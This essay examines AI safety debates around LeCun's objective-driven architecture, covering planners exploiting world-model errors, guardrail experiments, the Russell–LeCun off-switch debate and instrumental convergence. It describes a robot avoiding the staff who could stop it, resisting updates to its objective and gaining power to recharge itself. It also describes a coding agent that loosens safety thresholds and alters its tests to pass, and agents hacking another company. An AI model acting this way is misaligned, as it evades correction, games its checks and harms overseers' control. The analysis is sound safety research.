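Experiments show that planners exploit errors in learned world models. Some of the evidence comes from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote. The team studied planners that repeatedly adjust their actions in whichever direction lowers the predicted cost. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that planners can work this way. In a maze task, the world model's predicted distance to the goal fell as planning went on but the actual distance in a simulator didn't, because the planner had found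 actions that worked only in the world model.

The researchers tried to fix the problem with more data by running the planner's faulty plans in the simulator and retraining the model on what really happened. This raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 per cent but made no difference on two other tasks. They got better results by training the model on inputs with small changes chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. Success rose from 76 to 92 per cent on a block-pushing task and from 80 to 96 per cent on a task with a wall.

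In that study, a slower planner called the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between prediction and reality. This method samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones near them and repeats. But Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that it can also produce worse plans when it searches for longer. They ran it on two published world models that LeCun co-developed, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, and carried out its current plan after every round of search. On a task that required passing through a door in a wall, the predicted cost kept falling, but the share of plans that succeeded fell from 56 per cent after 11 rounds to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60.

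The cause on that task was a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action. The usual measure of the model's accuracy looked normal, but the planner chose plans that exploited the error. When Tian and colleagues used predicted cost to tell plans that would fail from plans that would succeed, it did about as well as chance. This matters for guardrails because LeCun's guardrail costs are calculated from the same kind of prediction.

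Some of these results are better for LeCun. In six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the planner lost at most 8 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point in the search, though in the other seven it lost between 14 and 68 per cent. Adding a small network that checks whether the planned actions could produce the predicted movement raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent. Replanning after each attempt, as LeCun proposes, also helped a good deal. However, all these experiments measured whether the agent reached its goal. Replanning can help with that by correcting a wrong turn, but it can't undo a collision.

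### A guardrail tested on parking

Nobody has tested guardrails in LeCun's complete architecture, since it doesn't exist yet. The closest experiment uses LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from the model's imagined future how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle, and heavily penalised any plan that the network expected to end in a collision. This penalty is very nearly a guardrail cost in LeCun's sense. They compared this method with a stricter system of their own on 96 parking problems of each type. An attempt counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, in the lorry's case, jackknifed.

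| Task | Unsafe, with penalty | Parked, with penalty | Unsafe, with shield | Parked, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 29.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Lorry with trailer | 41.7% | 35.4% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Car in a realistic scene | 12.5% | 57.3% | 0% | 99.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the learned penalty's poor performance to errors in both the predicted future and the network that scored it. Their shield instead converts the prediction into physical positions and surrounds each one with a margin for error, based on the model's errors on 1,000 recorded drives. It checks the worst position within the margin and accepts a manoeuvre only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards. When the researchers removed the margins, unsafe attempts returned in two of the three tasks.

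So a guardrail on a learned world model can work, at least for parking. The shield relies on obstacles staying still and on stopping always being safe, and many tasks lack these advantages. Its safety margins come from ordinary recorded driving, so its mathematical guarantee holds for a chosen plan only if the model's errors on that plan resemble those in the recordings. A planner could break that condition by favouring plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. The 288 attempts without an accident are also still compatible with a true accident rate of about 1 per cent, which would be unacceptable in commercial aviation.

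Results from language-model agents are also mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent's decisions does not steadily make the agent safer and can make it complete fewer tasks.

### Guardrails that allow for doubt

The shield succeeds partly because it accounts for how wrong its predictions might be. Seo and colleagues do something similar by training several networks to predict the next state and treating strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. LeCun's 2023 slides list "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" among the problems still to solve, and he told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. But he made that remark about curiosity, and recommended that a system unsure of an action's outcome take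 the action and learn from the result. A guardrail would usually have to block such an action, so a robot with both curiosity and guardrails would need some way to decide when it is safe to experiment.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and is designed to account for uncertainty. It would answer questions by weighing many possible explanations of the evidence. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

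Suppose the best theory, with a 90 per cent probability, is that the physiotherapy room will be empty and plan C carries a 1 per cent risk of injury. The other theory, with a 10 per cent probability, is that a class is about to start, which would make the risk 60 per cent. A planner that relies only on the best theory would calculate a risk of 1 per cent. Bengio's guardrail would weight both risks by their probabilities and get 6.9 per cent, so it would block the plan if the limit were 5 per cent. LeCun's option of planning for the worst case could also reject plan C, but only if his world model included the class among its possible futures.

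Bengio's approach therefore deals best with wrong predictions, and keeping the guardrail separate from the planner gives it no incentive to approve a plan. The planner could still find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, and weighing every plausible theory is far harder in a real hospital than in an example with two theories. People must also define harm, and if they forgot to include damage to oxygen tubes, the guardrail could predict with certainty that the robot would drive over one and still allow the plan.

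## Whether an AI with fears and drives would resist being controlled

In the examples so far, the hospital robot caused harm because its guardrail or its world model was wrong. An accurate world model raises a different problem, because the robot may predict that people are going to stop it. An AI can achieve almost any goal more reliably if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps anyone from changing the goal. Very different goals therefore lead to the same subgoals, a thesis AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton repeated a version of this thesis in September 2026, warning that an AI could work out subgoals that give it a reason to eliminate humans, even with no malicious person involved.

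The thesis bears on LeCun's claim because fear, in his sense, is a high predicted cost, and his planner chooses actions that lower that cost. If the robot predicts a high cost from being shut down, it both fears the shutdown and has a motive to avoid it.

### When staff can stop the robot

Suppose staff stop the robot on two out of five trips along route B, the long way round. A completed delivery by that route costs 5 and a failed one costs 10, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A stop costs 3 more than the robot expects, so the robot fears it. A detour through the basement takes longer but passes no staff, and it costs 6.

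| Plan | Expected task cost | Guardrail cost for avoiding staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the long way round | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| D: the basement | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Without the guardrail, the robot takes the basement route. It has no built-in survival instinct or wish to be free. It avoids the staff as it would avoid a lift that often jams, because they could delay it. This supports LeCun's critics. But adding the guardrail, a single term in the robot's objective, sends it back to route B. That supports LeCun, provided that someone thought to include the term.

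Avoiding people isn't always the best plan, even without a guardrail. If the probability of a stop is p, route B's expected total is 5 + 5p, so the basement route is better only when p is above 0.2. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a related complaint that nobody in a 2019 argument between LeCun and his critics realised they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal.

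The guardrail also has to outweigh whatever is at stake. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine and a failure has a cost of 100, route B has an expected cost of 43, so the robot goes back to the basement route, which has an expected cost of 16. LeCun could avoid this by making the guardrail an absolute limit, but it is less clear what the limit would apply to. His guardrails score predicted states, and an empty basement corridor looks the same whether the robot is avoiding the staff or taking the shortest route. Penalizing every route without staff would end most night deliveries.

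Designers could instead change the cost of a stop. If a stop by staff cost 7 instead of 10, route B would cost 5.8, and the robot would choose it over the basement without a guardrail. Any figure between 5 and 7.5 would work. Below 5, the robot would score a stop as better than a delivery and might seek out someone to stop it. The right range depends on the task and the alternatives, so the designers would need a rule for setting the cost each time.

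### Hunger, pain and curiosity

The delivery robot has only its task to pursue, but LeCun's 2022 paper also gives robots standing drives. Byrnes argues that three of these would give an AI reasons to resist control. An AI with a hunger drive might realize that people may not want to recharge it, which would give it a reason to sweet-talk them or, better, to get into a position where it can recharge without permission. An AI that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over people who might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious AI may expect people to run out of interesting things for it to do, which would give it a reason to explore without asking.

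Byrnes considers two replies. The first is that designers could leave these drives out. He answers that an AI may need curiosity to work at all, and that useful motivations, such as wanting to design a better solar cell, lead to the same subgoals. The second is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues, so we should treat our AIs well. Byrnes points out that people also have kindness, friendship and respect for norms. Sociopaths also feel hunger, but treating them kindly doesn't make them kind, though they may cooperate as long as it benefits them.

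LeCun's paper doesn't specify how the planner scores the time after a shutdown, which affects how strongly a drive would make a robot resist being turned off. If the planner assigns that time zero cost, a robot that expects only discomfort would score shutdown as better than staying on, while one that expects pleasure, a negative cost, would score it as worse. So Byrnes's argument shows that the drives can produce a motive to resist, but how strong that motive is, and whether the robot would instead favor shutdown, depends on numbers that nobody has yet chosen.

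LeCun's later version, in an August 2025 LinkedIn post reported by midian182, hardwires submission, empathy and simple safety rules, but not hunger. The robot would therefore no longer value a charged battery for its own sake. It would still have subgoals of keeping its battery charged and avoiding damage, because it can't deliver anything with a dead battery or serious damage. LeCun keeps curiosity more directly, since he still recommends, in LeCun and Manyika, that future systems try actions whose results they can't predict.

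The later version limits how long the motive lasts. A robot with a single errand has no use for its battery once the errand is over, whereas hunger keeps returning. But a hospital that buys a delivery robot will probably want it to make deliveries all year, which would give it a lasting reason to keep itself running.

### Domination without a drive to dominate

LeCun's best-known reply is that critics attribute the drive to dominate to intelligence when it is a product of evolution. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in "Don't Fear the Terminator," a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence, like horns, does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Animals evolved a survival instinct, which in some species led to an impulse to dominate others. On their view, AI never had to evolve, so it would have no such impulse unless someone built one in.

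This is a good reply to films in which robots come to hate their makers, but not to the basement example, where the robot avoids the staff without any impulse to dominate them. LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, since otherwise orangutans, which are clever but not social, would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan may have little to gain by dominating other orangutans, or may not plan far enough ahead to see it. In LeCun's planner, a subgoal is only as strong as the cost it helps to avoid, which was 1 point in the basement example and 37 points once the medicine was urgent (or 27 after the guardrail).

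This reply is also in tension with the 2022 paper. A Vanity Fair article that LeCun quoted in 2019 reports him telling the BBC that robots would be safe because nobody would build them with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. In the 2022 paper, he proposed building in hunger, pain and instinctive fears. Social drives that favour people might balance these, but the machine's safety would then depend on that balance.

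### The 2019 exchange with Russell and Bengio

The Scientific American article set off a public argument on Facebook, which Ben Pace transcribed in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a simple mathematical world in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button however small the chance of a shutdown, because the agent loses no reward by pressing it. The hospital robot, by contrast, lost an extra point by taking its detour.

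Zador objected that killing people is rarely a good plan in the real world, because they retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. His answer seems right, since a robot can be uncontrollable without hurting anyone.

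LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people can build superintelligent machines and yet give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He has similarly said that HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had an objective but no limits on how to pursue it. He thought that if safeguards failed, people could add new terms to the objective or, as a last resort, send in a second AI built only to disable the first. He expected the second AI to win because specialised machines beat general ones.

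Russell's best counterexample came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that they notice the mistake and fix it. Both are right about Facebook, but its ranking system could not predict that engineers were about to change its objective, and a planner might be able to. If the hospital's engineers intend to add a term that slows the robot down, and the robot judges tomorrow's deliveries by today's objective, it will score a plan that prevents the update higher than one that allows it.

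One defence is to limit how far ahead the robot plans, though this would give up some of what the design is for. A robot that plans only the next ten minutes doesn't take tomorrow's update into account. But the critic is meant to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan, and LeCun wants machines that can plan a trip to Paris.

By the end of the exchange, LeCun had listed several points on which he thought he and Russell might agree. One was that people must be able to update an AI's objectives, and must do so when bad effects appear, because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He also said that AI would be much easier to control than people because we could modify its intrinsic objective directly. But the design in the 2022 paper doesn't allow the intrinsic cost module to be modified from outside. LeCun could reconcile the two by letting only the designers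 replace the module between versions, but they would then also have to make sure the robot allows it.

Yoshua Bengio took a middle position. He thought people might well learn to align AI with human values, and suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. His main worry was that people would have less warning as AI grows more powerful, because it would find gaps in its objective more easily and do more damage through them. LeCun still disagrees that there would be little warning. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

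Bengio has since moved further from LeCun's position. According to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he said at a summit in Delhi early that year that AI should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give it dangerous drives and desires. Both men therefore link goals to drives, but LeCun still wants to build AI that has goals.

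### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Much of the 2019 argument was about whether a good enough objective is easy or nearly impossible to write. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy tried to answer this mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the plan with the best expected outcome according to a fixed objective, which only approximates what its designers want. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes.

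They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the result of acting with no knowledge at all. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' wishes, in bits, that an objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, W)

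Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. V is the safety threshold. W is roughly how well the world turns out, by the designers' standards, when the agent pursues an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and grows without limit as W approaches zero.

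The required size of the objective depends heavily on the inputs. With V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

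The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of any other. This poorly describes a rule like "don't run people over", which covers countless outcomes. A second theorem assumes that the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be huge, because a group may be no easier to attain than its members. This seems doubtful for broad groups. A robot in almost any hospital can bring about some outcome in which nobody gets hurt, although such outcomes are not all equally good.

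LeCun's 2022 design fits the theorem's other assumptions fairly well, since its intrinsic cost is fixed in advance and scores predicted states. The objectives he defended in 2019 do not fit, because they can be updated. Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies, updating the objective as the agent works and limiting the agent's capabilities. They prove that, under a mild condition, a sufficiently limited agent can do better than the harmless baseline even when its objective contains very little information. This supports LeCun's plan to start with machines about as clever as a rat, but it does not show that guardrails which work on those machines will work on much more capable ones.

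### Rogue agents and leaky sandboxes

In 2019, LeCun could say that almost no AI system was autonomous. By 2026, companies were running language models as agents, and in July some of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and called them "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

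If LeCun is right, the agents needed no wish to rebel, which fits his view that AI has no natural urge to dominate. But Russell was also warning about agents that break into another company's systems while doing what people asked. LeCun's explanation also raises a problem for his own proposal, because he wants to get his systems' objectives right by trial and error in sandboxes, and a badly built sandbox would be no safer with one of his planners inside it.

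These incidents are only partial evidence about objective-driven AI, because a pure language model lacks the search and guardrails of LeCun's design. LeCun can reasonably say that a system built to his design would have rejected a plan to hack another company. His critics can say that it would also search harder for ways to complete the task, including ways that no guardrail covers.

Emotions in language models raise a similar difficulty. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why such models sometimes seem to react emotionally, and found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that these could arise naturally because training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like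 traits. If so, a machine can acquire something like the mechanisms of emotion without LeCun's intrinsic cost or critic, and without its designers choosing which emotions it gets.

LeCun's design has the advantage that its engineers would know which module predicts costs and could check it for signs that the machine assigns a high cost to being switched off. Even Byrnes thinks it matters that such systems keep their world model and critic in separate, known places. He adds that if researchers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could compare the AI's motivations directly with what its designers intended, instead of relying on a perfect intrinsic cost.
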